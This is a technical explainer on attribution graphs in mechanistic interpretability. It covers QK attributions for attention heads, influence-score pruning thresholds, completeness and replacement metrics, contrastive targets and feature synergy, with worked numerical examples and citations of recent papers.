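QK attributions are only useful if a researcher knows which heads to examine. In a transcoder-based graph, an edge between distant layers sums the effects along every route through the attention heads in between, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. In GPT-2 small, a route can pass through any of 12 heads at each layer or skip them all. Five layers give 13⁵, or about 370,000 routes, before counting the different tokens a route could pass through.

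Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Several heads in the same layer may still contribute to an edge, but no edge can pass through a chain of heads. The contribution of head $h$ to the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$, called its head loading, is then

$$a_s\, a_t\,\big(v_t^{\top} W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\big)\, A^h_{ts},$$

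where $A^h_{ts}$ is the head's attention weight from the target's position to the source's. A large loading identifies a head that carried the information, and the QK attributions for that head then show why it attended there.

Edges through MLPs are no longer linear when the features come from residual stream autoencoders instead of transcoders. The original MLP lies between these features, so the edge has to use a gradient through it. Kamath and colleagues warn that such edges may be uninterpretable or may apply only to the prompt being studied. These edges can also be wrong for the same reason that attribution patching can.

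Two alternatives would have kept the transcoders. One adds features trained on the output of each attention layer, and the other replaces attention layers with "multi-token transcoders". In both cases, reconstruction errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions.

### What the new attributions found

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, QK attributions revealed two stages. First, heads at the earlier "Sally" token attend back to "Aunt", because "first name" features on the query side interact with "title preceding a name" features on the key side. These heads mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. Later, heads at the second "Aunt" attend to "Sally", because they respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

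To test this, Kamath and colleagues changed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature on "Sally" only where selected heads compute their attention, so the content available for copying stayed the same. When they removed the feature, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

For the World War II question, the heads carrying the answer had "correct answer" features on the key side. These heads attend to correct answers to some extent in any context, and more strongly when the context requires a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C confirmed their role. These features seem to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of the war, but the explanation is incomplete because error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens.

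The most surprising case was a question about whether the colour of a banana is yellow. The model answers "Yes", but if the prompt says red instead, it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model works out the colour of a banana and compares it with the colour in the prompt, as one might expect. In the yellow case, a "plausible properties of things" feature led to the answer, and in the red case a "discordant statements" feature did. Both features received strong inputs from the "banana" token. These inputs differed somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the opposite answers.

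The difference was in which heads carried the information, those the researchers call concordance heads or those they call discordance heads. Yellow on the query side and banana on the key side together raise the attention scores of concordance heads and lower those of discordance heads. Red and banana have the opposite effect. Both groups copy information from "banana", but the concordance heads turn it into a sign of plausibility and the discordance heads into a sign of error. The colour therefore affects the answer by determining which heads attend to "banana", and freezing attention removes this effect.

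The interventions support this account. On the yellow prompt, the researchers strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature in the query inputs of these heads. Attention from the colour word to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also flip the answer. Flipping "No" to "Yes" through concordance heads took larger changes than flipping "Yes" to "No" through discordance heads. The researchers suggest that several heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, and that the model accepts the statement only if all the checks succeed.

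The same heads also distinguish 18+5=23 from 18+6=23. Here the query side has a feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5, and this feature interacts with the "5" or "6" in the sum. The model seems to check a property of the equation without first computing the answer.

### Competition, inhibition and compensation

QK attributions explain attention scores, but a head copies according to its attention weights, which depend on the scores at all positions. Suppose a head chooses between two positions with scores of 4 and 2, so the softmax gives the first a weight of 0.88. If one query-side feature contributes 2 to both scores, it accounts for half of the first score, but removing it leaves scores of 2 and 0 and the same weight of 0.88. Suppose another feature lowers the second score from 5 to 2. Without it, the first position's weight would be only 0.27. This feature still does not appear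 in the breakdown of the first position's score.

Kamath and colleagues can get information about such inhibition by computing attributions, including negative ones, at every position. But they have no automatic way to find the important cases, so a researcher has to inspect the competing positions by hand.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku where inhibition seems to matter a great deal. They wrote 185 sentences that list five cities and claim that all are in one country, although one city is foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. The head's query vectors for a country pointed away from the key vectors for its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47, and were almost unrelated to those for foreign cities (0.01). This suggests that the foreign city gets the most attention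 largely because the head suppresses attention to the others. Luger and colleagues have so far studied only one pair of tokens at a time, and acknowledge that this would miss any logic based on competition between keys. For example, a head could implement "attend to A if present, otherwise B" just by giving A a higher score.

Attention heads can compensate for one another, which makes the explanations harder to test. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. They think later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop, a form of backup behaviour. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they got the same effect by intervening on fewer than half as many heads. An intervention on one head may therefore have little effect even if that head's QK attributions are correct.

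Attributions on single prompts can also suggest a rule that is too broad. Luger and colleagues studied a head that links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776" in 1776. Attributions on individual examples were consistent with a rule for all years from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

A re-examination of the head that selects multiple-choice answers found that none of the texts that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question. The head seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant and copy it, with nearly all the complexity in the QK circuit. If so, a graph with frozen attention shows the copying but not how the head finds what to copy.

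### Other ways to trace attention

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method that deals with competition directly by explaining a head's weight on one position after the softmax.

1. Split the residual stream into the outputs of earlier heads, MLPs and embeddings.
2. Split the head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, using singular value decomposition.
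3. Treat each earlier component's output along each direction as a candidate "signal".
4. Score the signals with integrated gradients of the actual attention weight.
5. Remove the signals in order of score, recomputing the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold.

Repeating this for the heads found further upstream gives a circuit. The method needs one forward pass of the model and no second prompt or trained replacement. An earlier version approximated the softmax with a linear function and did not pair components with directions. On the name task in Gemma-2 2B, the earlier version's circuits averaged 7,086 edges, compared with 215 for ACC++.

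The smaller circuits still preserve the attention decisions by the method's own criterion, but many of their signals failed a test of interpretability. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal, then tested whether the description fitted texts that strongly activate the signal better than random texts. By this standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The edges in these circuits also represent only causes of attention. ACC++ therefore traces why a head attended but not how the model built the content that the head copied, which is roughly the opposite of the gap in a standard attribution graph.

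Another approach replaces the attention layers as well as the MLPs. Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, is a trained substitute for an attention layer, made of many small attention units, only a few of which are active at a time. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined it with transcoders in a two-layer model and recovered an induction circuit, though the model was too weak to show much else. By April 2026, Neuronpedia users could generate attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B using "complete replacement models" of this kind, which the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University developed (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, 2026). Each Lorsa unit is a node in the graph, with a list of the single features and feature pairs that contributed most to its attention.

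Lorsa learns its own QK circuits, so it could reproduce a layer's output while computing attention differently from that layer, much as a transcoder can compute the right output in the wrong way. Another limitation, which Luger and colleagues point out, is that each Lorsa unit writes in only one direction, so a behaviour such as copying any repeated word gets split across many units.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) compares query-key pairs that match on a chosen property, such as a semantic category, with pairs that don't, and uses no learned features. The difference isolates the directions a head uses to compare that property. The method measures how much of an attention score the chosen properties explain, but it can only find properties that a researcher thought to test.

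Researchers can also change the model so that its attention is easier to trace. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tuned GPT-2 until 0.22% of its attention connections remained active, while its loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. Accounting for 90% of an edge in an attribution graph took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs in the sparse model than in the original. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried most of the connection from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original. But this explains the fine-tuned model, and the original may compute the answer differently.

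### When freezing is harmless

*Whose Effect Is It?* measures how much of an effect depends on changes in attention. The experiments used pairs of matched prompts in six small models. At each of 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region, they replaced the whole residual stream with its value from the other prompt, then repeated the patch with all later attention patterns frozen. Freezing preserved 0.90 of the total effect.

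Freezing attention preserved much less of the effect of learned interventions. Distributed alignment search trains a direction in the residual stream so that patching only the part along that direction produces the other prompt's answer. With attention frozen, these patches kept only 0.61 of their total effect, and just 0.25 at places where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

In one example, the researchers patched the verb "cherished" in a film review, at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Patching along the learned direction produced 0.86 of the effect of switching the entire review, but only 0.09 with attention frozen. Patching the whole state there also produced 0.09. The learned direction makes later positions attend more to the verb, which the natural difference between the two reviews barely does.

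Freezing is therefore mostly harmless when the alternative would leave the model attending to the same places. If "Dallas" becomes another city, the relevant heads can still attend to the city and copy something different. Matched prompts are usually like this, which probably helps explain the figure of 0.90. Freezing loses the most when the alternatives differ in where the model should attend. In the World War II question, for example, changing the answer from B to C means attending to a different option. We can learn little about such prompts from the average. It also doesn't measure the error in attribution graphs, because their edges describe a feature's whole contribution on one prompt, not a swap between two prompts.

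The result for learned directions also complicates testing a graph by steering, because steering strongly along a feature's direction can change attention in ways the original computation did not. *Whose Effect Is It?* recommends repeating the intervention with attention frozen. If the effect mostly disappears, it depended on changes in attention, and a graph with fixed attention could not have predicted it.

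## Influence scores and the pruning threshold

Ameisen and colleagues make attribution graphs readable by keeping only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. The graph a researcher sees therefore depends on the definition of influence and the pruning threshold.

A node's direct edge to the output is a poor measure of its importance, because much of its effect may pass through other features, as when Dallas features promote "Austin" through Texas features. The influence score therefore adds up every path from a node to the output. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Influence predicted the size of the change best, followed by direct edges and then the feature's activation.

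### From edge weights to influence

The algorithm has five steps.

1. Take the absolute value of every edge weight.
2. Divide the edges into each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Multiply the edges along each path to get the path's strength, and add up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes.
4. Average each node's total over the output logits, weighting each logit by the probability of its token.
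5. Sort the nodes by this score and keep the top ones, up to 80% of the sum of all scores.

If $A_{s\to t}$ is the edge weight from source $s$ to target $t$, the second step gives the matrix

$$\bar A_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s\to t}|}{\sum_u |A_{u\to t}|},$$

with a row for each target and a column for each source. Each entry is the share of the target's unsigned input that comes from one source. Multiplying this matrix by itself gives the paths of length two, because $(\bar A^2)_{ts} = \sum_u \bar A_{tu}\bar A_{us}$ adds up the routes from $s$ to $t$ through every possible intermediate node $u$. The third power gives the paths of length three, and so on. *SCAN* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to edit a model's knowledge, builds up the same series. The sum over all lengths is

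$$B = \bar A + \bar A^2 + \bar A^3 + \cdots = (I-\bar A)^{-1} - I ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series ends after finitely many terms because edges only run forward through the model, so no path can be longer than the longest chain of nodes. The inverse gives the whole sum at once, without listing the paths.

The influence score of node $s$ is then

$$\operatorname{infl}(s) = \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{logits}} p_t\, B_{ts},$$

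where $p_t$ is the probability of the token. This follows the written description by Ameisen and colleagues. Their pseudocode puts the probabilities on the other side of $B$. With rows as targets, that would give every node a score of zero, since logits have no outgoing edges.

If the logits' probabilities add up to 1, a node's influence is also the probability that a random walk visits it. The walk starts at a logit, chosen according to its token's probability. At each step, it moves back to one of the current node's inputs, chosen according to the input's share. It ends when it reaches a token or error node, since these have no inputs.

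*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that implements the method. By default, the library includes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability. A feature that affects only a token with a probability of 0.05 can have an influence of at most 0.05. Users can also use the library to explain other functions of the logits, such as the difference between two of them.

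### An example with three features

Suppose a graph has one logit, which receives edges of 8, 3 and 1 from features F1, F2 and F3. F1 gets all its input from token e1, F2 gets equal amounts from tokens e1 and e2, and F3 gets all its input from e2. There are no error nodes, and the logit has a weight of 1.

The logit's inputs add up to 12, so the three features have influences of 8/12, 3/12 and 1/12. Token e1 gets all of F1's influence and half of F2's, which is 0.667 + 0.125 = 0.792. Token e2 gets the other half of F2's influence and all of F3's, which is 0.125 + 0.083 = 0.208.

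| Node | Influence | Cumulative share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | 0.792 | 40% |
| F1 | 0.667 | 73% |
| F2 | 0.250 | 85% |
| e2 | 0.208 | 96% |
| F3 | 0.083 | 100% |

The scores add up to 2. The pseudocode keeps nodes whose cumulative share is at most the threshold, so an 80% threshold keeps only e1 and F1. The pruned graph has a single path, from e1 through F1 to the logit.

Other implementations can give a different graph at the same threshold. The instructions for the *circuit-tracer* code on GitHub describe keeping the smallest number of nodes whose cumulative influence reaches the threshold. Under that rule, F2 stays because it takes the total past 80%. One node at the boundary makes little difference in a graph with thousands of nodes.

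The treatment of special nodes can matter more. An implementation may always keep token nodes so that every word of the prompt remains visible, which would restore e2 in the example. The circuit-tracer instructions don't say whether it does this, so anyone comparing node counts would need to check the code. *DifFRACT*, which applies the method to image generators, ranks input nodes together with features when pruning but always keeps error nodes.

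The second stage prunes the edges between the remaining nodes. The algorithm normalizes the inputs again without the deleted nodes and recomputes the influences. An edge's score is its share of the target's input multiplied by the target's influence, or by the token's probability if the target is a logit. The algorithm then keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total score.

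If the node stage keeps e1, F1 and F2, the logit's remaining inputs are 8 from F1 and 3 from F2. The edges from e1 to F1 and from F1 to the logit each score 8/11, or 0.727, and the two edges on the path through F2 each score 3/11, or 0.273. All four edges are needed to reach 98%, so none are pruned. After renormalization, e1 also accounts for all of F2's input, although it supplied only half of it in the full graph.

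### What 80% of influence means

Ameisen and colleagues write that readers can interpret the thresholds, "very roughly speaking", as the share of influence on the logits that remains after pruning. An 80% threshold does not mean that the pruned graph explains 80% of the model's behaviour. The algorithm never runs the model with the deleted nodes removed. It computes the percentage from the graph's edges, and the graph can misrepresent the model.

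The total also counts the same contribution more than once. In the example, the scores add up to 2 because each path to the logit has two steps, and each node's score includes the full contribution of every path through it. In general, the total equals the average number of steps in the random walk, so long chains account for more of it than short ones.

Pruning by cumulative influence can remove a major route to the output. Suppose a logit gets 60% of its input through a chain of nine features that starts at one token, and 40% through a single feature that starts at another token. The token and nine features on the long chain each have an influence of 0.6, for a total of 6. The token and feature on the short path each have an influence of 0.4, for a total of 0.8, so the short path has only 12% of the total influence. A cut that keeps 80% of the total influence deletes the short path's feature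 under either boundary rule, which removes 40% of the logit's input.

Per-layer transcoders should be more prone to this problem than cross-layer ones. In the earlier chain of Copenhagen features, for example, each feature would have received credit for the same information.

Influence also doesn't depend on the sign of an edge's weight. If the edge from F2 to the logit were −3 instead of 3, every score in the table would be the same. The logit's net input would be 8 − 3 + 1 = 6, but a graph containing only F1 would show an input of 8 and omit the inhibition. Ameisen and colleagues mention an alternative first step that sets negative weights to zero instead of taking absolute values. F2 would then have no influence, and pruning would always delete it.

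### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph comes from parts that the method can explain, as opposed to error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives short definitions of both. Completeness is the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, averaged over the nodes with weights equal to their influence. Replacement is the fraction of influence that runs all the way from the tokens to the logits through features alone. As formulas,

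$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(1-\varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t w_t}, \qquad \text{replacement} = \frac{\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{tokens}} \operatorname{infl}(s)}{\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{tokens}} \operatorname{infl}(s) + \sum_{s\,\in\,\text{errors}} \operatorname{infl}(s)} .$$

Here $t$ runs over the features and logits, $w_t$ is node $t$'s influence (or its probability, for a logit), and $\varepsilon_t$ is the share of its input that comes from error nodes. The replacement score is also the probability that the random walk ends at a token rather than an error node.

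Completeness partly counts nodes that get some of their input from errors. If a fifth of every node's input comes from errors, completeness is 0.8 regardless of path length. The replacement score is lower because a path can reach an error at any step. It is 0.8², or 0.64, if all paths have two steps, and 0.8⁴, or 0.41, if they have four.

On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report similar completeness scores for the cross-layer transcoder (0.80) and per-layer transcoders (0.78), but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37 respectively. Per-layer graphs tend to have longer paths, which probably explains much of the difference in replacement scores.

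The scores count deleted nodes as errors to measure the loss from pruning. In the three-feature example, both scores are 1 before pruning, and their values after pruning depend on the implementation.

| Rule for an 80% cut | Nodes kept | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop before passing 80% | e1, F1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Keep the node that passes 80% | e1, F1, F2 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Also keep all tokens | e1, F1, F2, e2 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

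For the replacement score, Lindsey and colleagues add each deleted node's output to the error node at the same layer and position before taking absolute values. This order can hide a loss. Suppose two deleted features at one position have edges of +3 and −3 to the same target, and a remaining feature has an edge of 6. The deleted edges made up half of the target's unsigned input, but they cancel inside the error node, so the score shows no loss for that target.

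A replacement model can match the original model's outputs more closely and still have a lower replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's output probabilities closer to the original's. The KL divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) tried training transcoders directly on the replacement score and found the results unstable and noisy. With ordinary training, their cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B reached replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95.

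Comparing scores between studies is risky because prompts and definitions differ. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* scored unpruned graphs for 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, and both scores rose with conversation length. This is possibly because token embeddings have a smaller share of the influence in long contexts, but the paper does not establish the cause. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses the same two names for the share of a graph that runs through features its pipeline grouped by concept. In that paper, an ungrouped feature lowers the scores even if the transcoder reconstructed it perfectly.

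### How much to prune

Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one prompt at four thresholds. The prompt asks for another made-up acronym, for the International Advanced Security Group.

| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes but reduces completeness by 0.12, so the loss per deleted node is about ten times as large. This is expected when the algorithm deletes the least influential nodes first. But completeness declines gradually, and these four points give no clear reason to stop at 0.8.

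Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to preserve the paths that seemed important while keeping the graphs small enough to read. Their values, 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges, have nevertheless become common defaults. The documentation for the *circuit-tracer* package on PyPI lists both, and *DifFRACT* uses them for image generators. Hanna and colleagues use 0.95 for edges in their published example. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* keeps far more, with a node threshold of 0.95 that applies only to features. This typically reduces 600 to 5,000 features to 200 to 700.

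In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, though the exact numbers depend on prompt length. Most of the reduction in edges follows from the reduction in nodes, because the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. Keeping a tenth of the nodes therefore leaves roughly a hundredth of the edges, and the edge threshold removes about four-fifths of those. It still keeps 98% of the edge scores because most edges are very weak.

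Default pruning removes 20% of the "behaviour explained". This loss is a drop in completeness, so it describes the graph's inputs rather than a change in what the model does. It does not measure whether a deleted node could have changed the answer, or how much the graph's explanation changes from one threshold to the next.

Researchers can shrink a graph by pruning it or by training a sparser transcoder, which has fewer active features per token. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two approaches by pruning graphs from transcoders of different sparsity to the same final size. Replacement scores were worse with sparse training alone or very heavy pruning than with a combination of the two methods. They recommend training a transcoder with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the graph to size.

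Even after pruning, a graph often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The simplified diagrams in the papers show a small part of it, which researchers select and group by hand. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these diagrams, so the completeness of a pruned graph doesn't indicate how much of the computation its published diagram covers.

### Other pruning rules

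Some methods prune without ranking all nodes together. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which studies why models fail on benchmark questions, supports two rules for pruning edges. One keeps every edge whose absolute relevance exceeds a fixed value. The other applies a cumulative threshold separately at each layer. The method then discards everything that no longer connects to the output being explained.

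A separate threshold for each layer would help with the long chain described above. If the short path's feature shares a layer with one feature of the chain, the short path's feature has 40% of the influence in that layer. An 80% cut that keeps the node crossing the threshold would then keep both features. However, separate thresholds also keep at least one node in every layer, including layers that contribute little to the output.

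*ADAG* (2026), a system for describing attribution graphs automatically, builds them from the model's own MLP neurons. It keeps a neuron if its attribution exceeds a set fraction of the target, the sum of the top logits. Whether a neuron is kept therefore doesn't depend on how many others score higher. With a cumulative threshold, a longer chain elsewhere in the graph can cause a node to be pruned even though its own contribution hasn't changed. However, a fixed fraction can exclude many small contributions that are large in total.

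### Graphs that are never computed in full

All of these rules require the edges to be computed first. Computing a full graph takes a backward pass for each active feature, and the number of active features grows with the length of the prompt. Hanna and colleagues warn that the matrix of edges can also become too large to store.

For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build the graph adaptively, starting from the output.

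1. Compute the edges into the logits.
2. Estimate the influence of every node found so far, treating unexpanded features as errors.
3. Choose the unexpanded features with the most influence and compute the edges into them.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the graph has the desired number of expanded nodes.

Low-ranked features are never expanded, so their own causes stay unknown. In the three-feature example, the first pass finds F1, F2 and F3. Suppose there is time to expand only F1. The causes of F2 and F3 are then not traced, so e1's influence is 0.667 instead of 0.792, and e2 does not appear in the graph.

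The estimates can only rise as the algorithm expands more features, because each expansion adds paths and removes none. A node can therefore look unimportant just because the algorithm hasn't yet expanded the features that carry its influence. Suppose one early feature provides all the input to 100 later features, each with an influence of 0.005. In the full graph, the early feature has an influence of 0.5 and ranks near the top. But if the budget runs out before the algorithm expands any of the 100, the early feature's estimate includes none of this influence, and the feature can be left out even though pruning the full graph would have kept it.

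The limit on feature nodes can matter even for prompts of ordinary length. The PyPI package's documentation gives a default maximum of 7,500, whereas the GitHub instructions set no limit by default. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku averages 235 active features per token, so a prompt would exceed 7,500 features after about 32 tokens.

The adaptive graphs in *DifFRACT* can leave many features unexpanded. An image has over a thousand positions, and a typical graph for an image feature has about 10,000 nodes before the method merges copies of the same feature at different positions. The procedure allows at most 1,000 backward passes, which take about 40 minutes on one high-end GPU. It folds the edges from unexpanded features into "truncation-error" nodes, separate from the nodes for transcoder errors. Keeping them separate is useful because more computation can shrink a truncation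 error, while reducing a transcoder error requires a better transcoder.

After merging, the graphs have about 900 to 1,000 nodes. Pruning with the usual thresholds then removes much less than it does in language models, reducing the number of nodes by a factor of 2.4 and the number of edges by a factor of 10. Much of the selection happens before pruning, so the small reduction doesn't mean that the final graph is close to complete.

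## Weak paths that decide an output

An influence score measures how much of the output logits' input passes through a node, not whether the model would have chosen a different token without that node. A path with very little influence can still be decision-relevant, meaning that removing it would change the model's choice.

Adding a second logit to the three-feature graph from the previous section shows how a weak path can decide an output. The target token's logit receives 8 from F1, 3 from F2 and 1 from F3, for a total of 12. Suppose a rival token's logit receives the same 8 from F1 and 3 from F2, plus 0.5 from a constant bias, for a total of 11.5. The model outputs the target token by a margin of 0.5. Without F3, the target's logit falls to 11 and the model outputs the rival token instead.

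F3 supplies one twelfth (about 8%) of the target's input. Its influence score is even lower, because the standard score weights each logit by its token's probability. If no other token has a noticeable probability, the softmax gives the target 0.62 and the rival 0.38. F3 has no edge to the rival, so its influence is 0.62 × 0.083, or about 5%. Both prompt tokens and both other features rank above it, and pruning would delete it even at a threshold of 95%. F1 has an influence of about 68%, but removing it lowers both logits by 8 and leaves the margin at 0.5.

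For a node $s$ that acts on the logits directly, removal flips the choice between the target $y$ and the rival $r$ when

$$A_{s\to y} - A_{s\to r} > z_y - z_r ,$$

where $z_y$ and $z_r$ are the two logits. The influence score uses neither side of this inequality. It can even move the wrong way. If the rival's bias were −1.5, the target would lead by 2.5 and removing F3 would no longer matter. But the target's probability would rise to 0.92, and F3's influence would rise with it, to nearly 8%.

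All this follows from the definition of influence, which doesn't tell us how often real graphs lose a feature like F3. Some studies measure how often the chosen token changes, but only for whole circuits. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, report "hard faithfulness", the share of prompts on which a circuit picks the same token as the full model. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, kept only 100 of the thousands of transcoder features active on each prompt. In a tuning run on 500 prompts from the name task, the prediction changed on 44.6%. This is much heavier pruning than keeping the usual 80% of influence, and the figure doesn't separate the loss of single decisive features from the combined loss of thousands.

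### Explaining the difference between two answers

One remedy is to build the graph for the difference between the two logits, which is called a contrastive target.

| Source | Edge to target | Edge to rival | Edge to the difference | Share of unsigned input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| F2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| F3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Bias | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 33% |

F3 now has two thirds of the influence, and so does the prompt token that activates it. F1 and F2 disappear, so the contrastive graph no longer shows why these two tokens were the leading candidates. An investigator needs both graphs to see why these tokens led and what decided between them.

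Contrastive targets are easy to use, since circuit-tracer supports them and its PyPI page links to a tutorial. Attribution patching usually has a contrastive target already, because its metric is often a logit difference.

This contrast requires the investigator to already know the right alternative. The second most likely token is a natural default, but it can be the wrong choice. Suppose a third token in the example has a logit of 5 and receives no contribution from F1. Removing F1 leaves the target at 4 and the rival at 3.5, so the third token becomes the most likely. F1 therefore affects which token ranks first, but the contrast with the second token gives it a score of zero.

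Some alternatives are not single tokens. A refusal, for example, can begin in many ways and may share its first word with a helpful answer. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) replaces the target logit with the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in the model's activations. This removes the need to choose a token, but still requires choosing a concept and training the probe.

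A second prompt can also supply the contrast, as in the pairs of prompts about known and invented people that exposed suppressed "can't answer" features. Ameisen and colleagues expect such pairs to be key to many future analyses. They also regard exploration without a prior hypothesis as a main benefit of attribution graphs, and acknowledge that having to guess the relevant inactive features reduces this benefit. Having to guess the relevant alternative reduces it too, since an auditor looking for unexpected behaviour may have no alternative to enter.

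*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) compares attribution graphs for the same prompt before and after editing one fact in the model's weights, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. Friedman and Song patched the features selected by this comparison into the unedited model, on up to 24 edits. The top 5% of features for the new answer raised its logit by 9.98, while the same number of features chosen only for their influence on that answer raised it by 5.90. The two selections did about equally well at lowering the old answer's logit (42.4 and 41.3). When they kept only features whose activation change exceeded the 99th percentile of changes on prompts about other subjects, selecting by influence alone did better.

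Contrast therefore seems to help most in finding what would produce the alternative, since plain influence was already good at finding strong support for the existing answer. The test measured how far a logit moved, not whether a small feature changed the answer, so it doesn't show whether plain influence also finds weak but decisive support. Editing the prompts also made the graphs less reliable, lowering the replacement score by a median of about 0.3.

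### Features that matter only together

Even with the right target, a score for each feature can miss effects that depend on combinations. Chen, He and Mesgarani define the synergy of two features as

$$\mathrm{Syn}(f,g) = M(\{f,g\}) - M(\{f\}) - M(\{g\}),$$

where $M$ is how much of the metric returns when an experimenter restores only the features in the braces. The table applies this to features A and B, which together produce an output of 1. The names of the structures come from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*.

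| Structure | Restore A or B alone | Restore both | Synergy | Remove A or B alone | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: needs both | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Adder: sums them | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| OR: needs either | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

As the table shows, whether patching one feature at a time finds an AND structure depends on the direction of patching.

Attribution graphs can also lose joint features because of the activation threshold. As in the earlier example, an input that supplies a small share of a feature's total can determine whether the feature activates, but the influence score has no term for this effect.

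Chen, He and Mesgarani tested whether accounting for synergy improves pruning. Their basic method, feature attribution patching (FAP), scores each feature occurrence (one transcoder feature at one token position). It multiplies the change in the feature between the clean and corrupted prompts by the gradient at each place the feature writes to, then sums the results. FAP keeps the $K$ highest-scoring occurrences on each prompt. It is a form of attribution patching and does not use the influence scores of attribution graphs. A variant, FAP-Synergy, re-ranks the features near the cutoff.

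1. Treat the clearly high-scoring features as the core and those near the cutoff as the boundary.
2. For each boundary feature, sample eight core features and measure its synergy with each.
3. Take the median, divide it by the median individual effect of the eight partners, and replace a negative result with zero.
4. Add three times this number to the feature's standardised original score and keep the top $K$.

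They then measured the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the replacement model with only the kept features, where lower is better. These are the results for 2,000 prompts from the name task.

| Features kept | Llama-3.2-1B, FAP | Llama-3.2-1B, FAP-Synergy | Gemma-2-2B, FAP | Gemma-2-2B, FAP-Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.33 | 1.22 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
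| 200 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 400 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 800 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The synergy correction helps when pruning keeps only 50 features, but it hardly helps at 100 and doesn't help at 400 or more. Chen, He and Mesgarani explain that a large enough set includes most of the meaningful features anyway. On the task with Python documentation strings, the gains at 50 were smaller (0.04 and 0.01). Keeping 75 features by the basic score works about as well as keeping 50 with the synergy correction, so the improvement is modest.

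FAP-Synergy can detect only some joint effects, so the convergence doesn't show that they stop mattering. If a feature is essential to one core feature and irrelevant to the rest, at least seven of its eight sampled synergies will be zero, and so will the median. The method also never tests features far below the cutoff, or groups of three.

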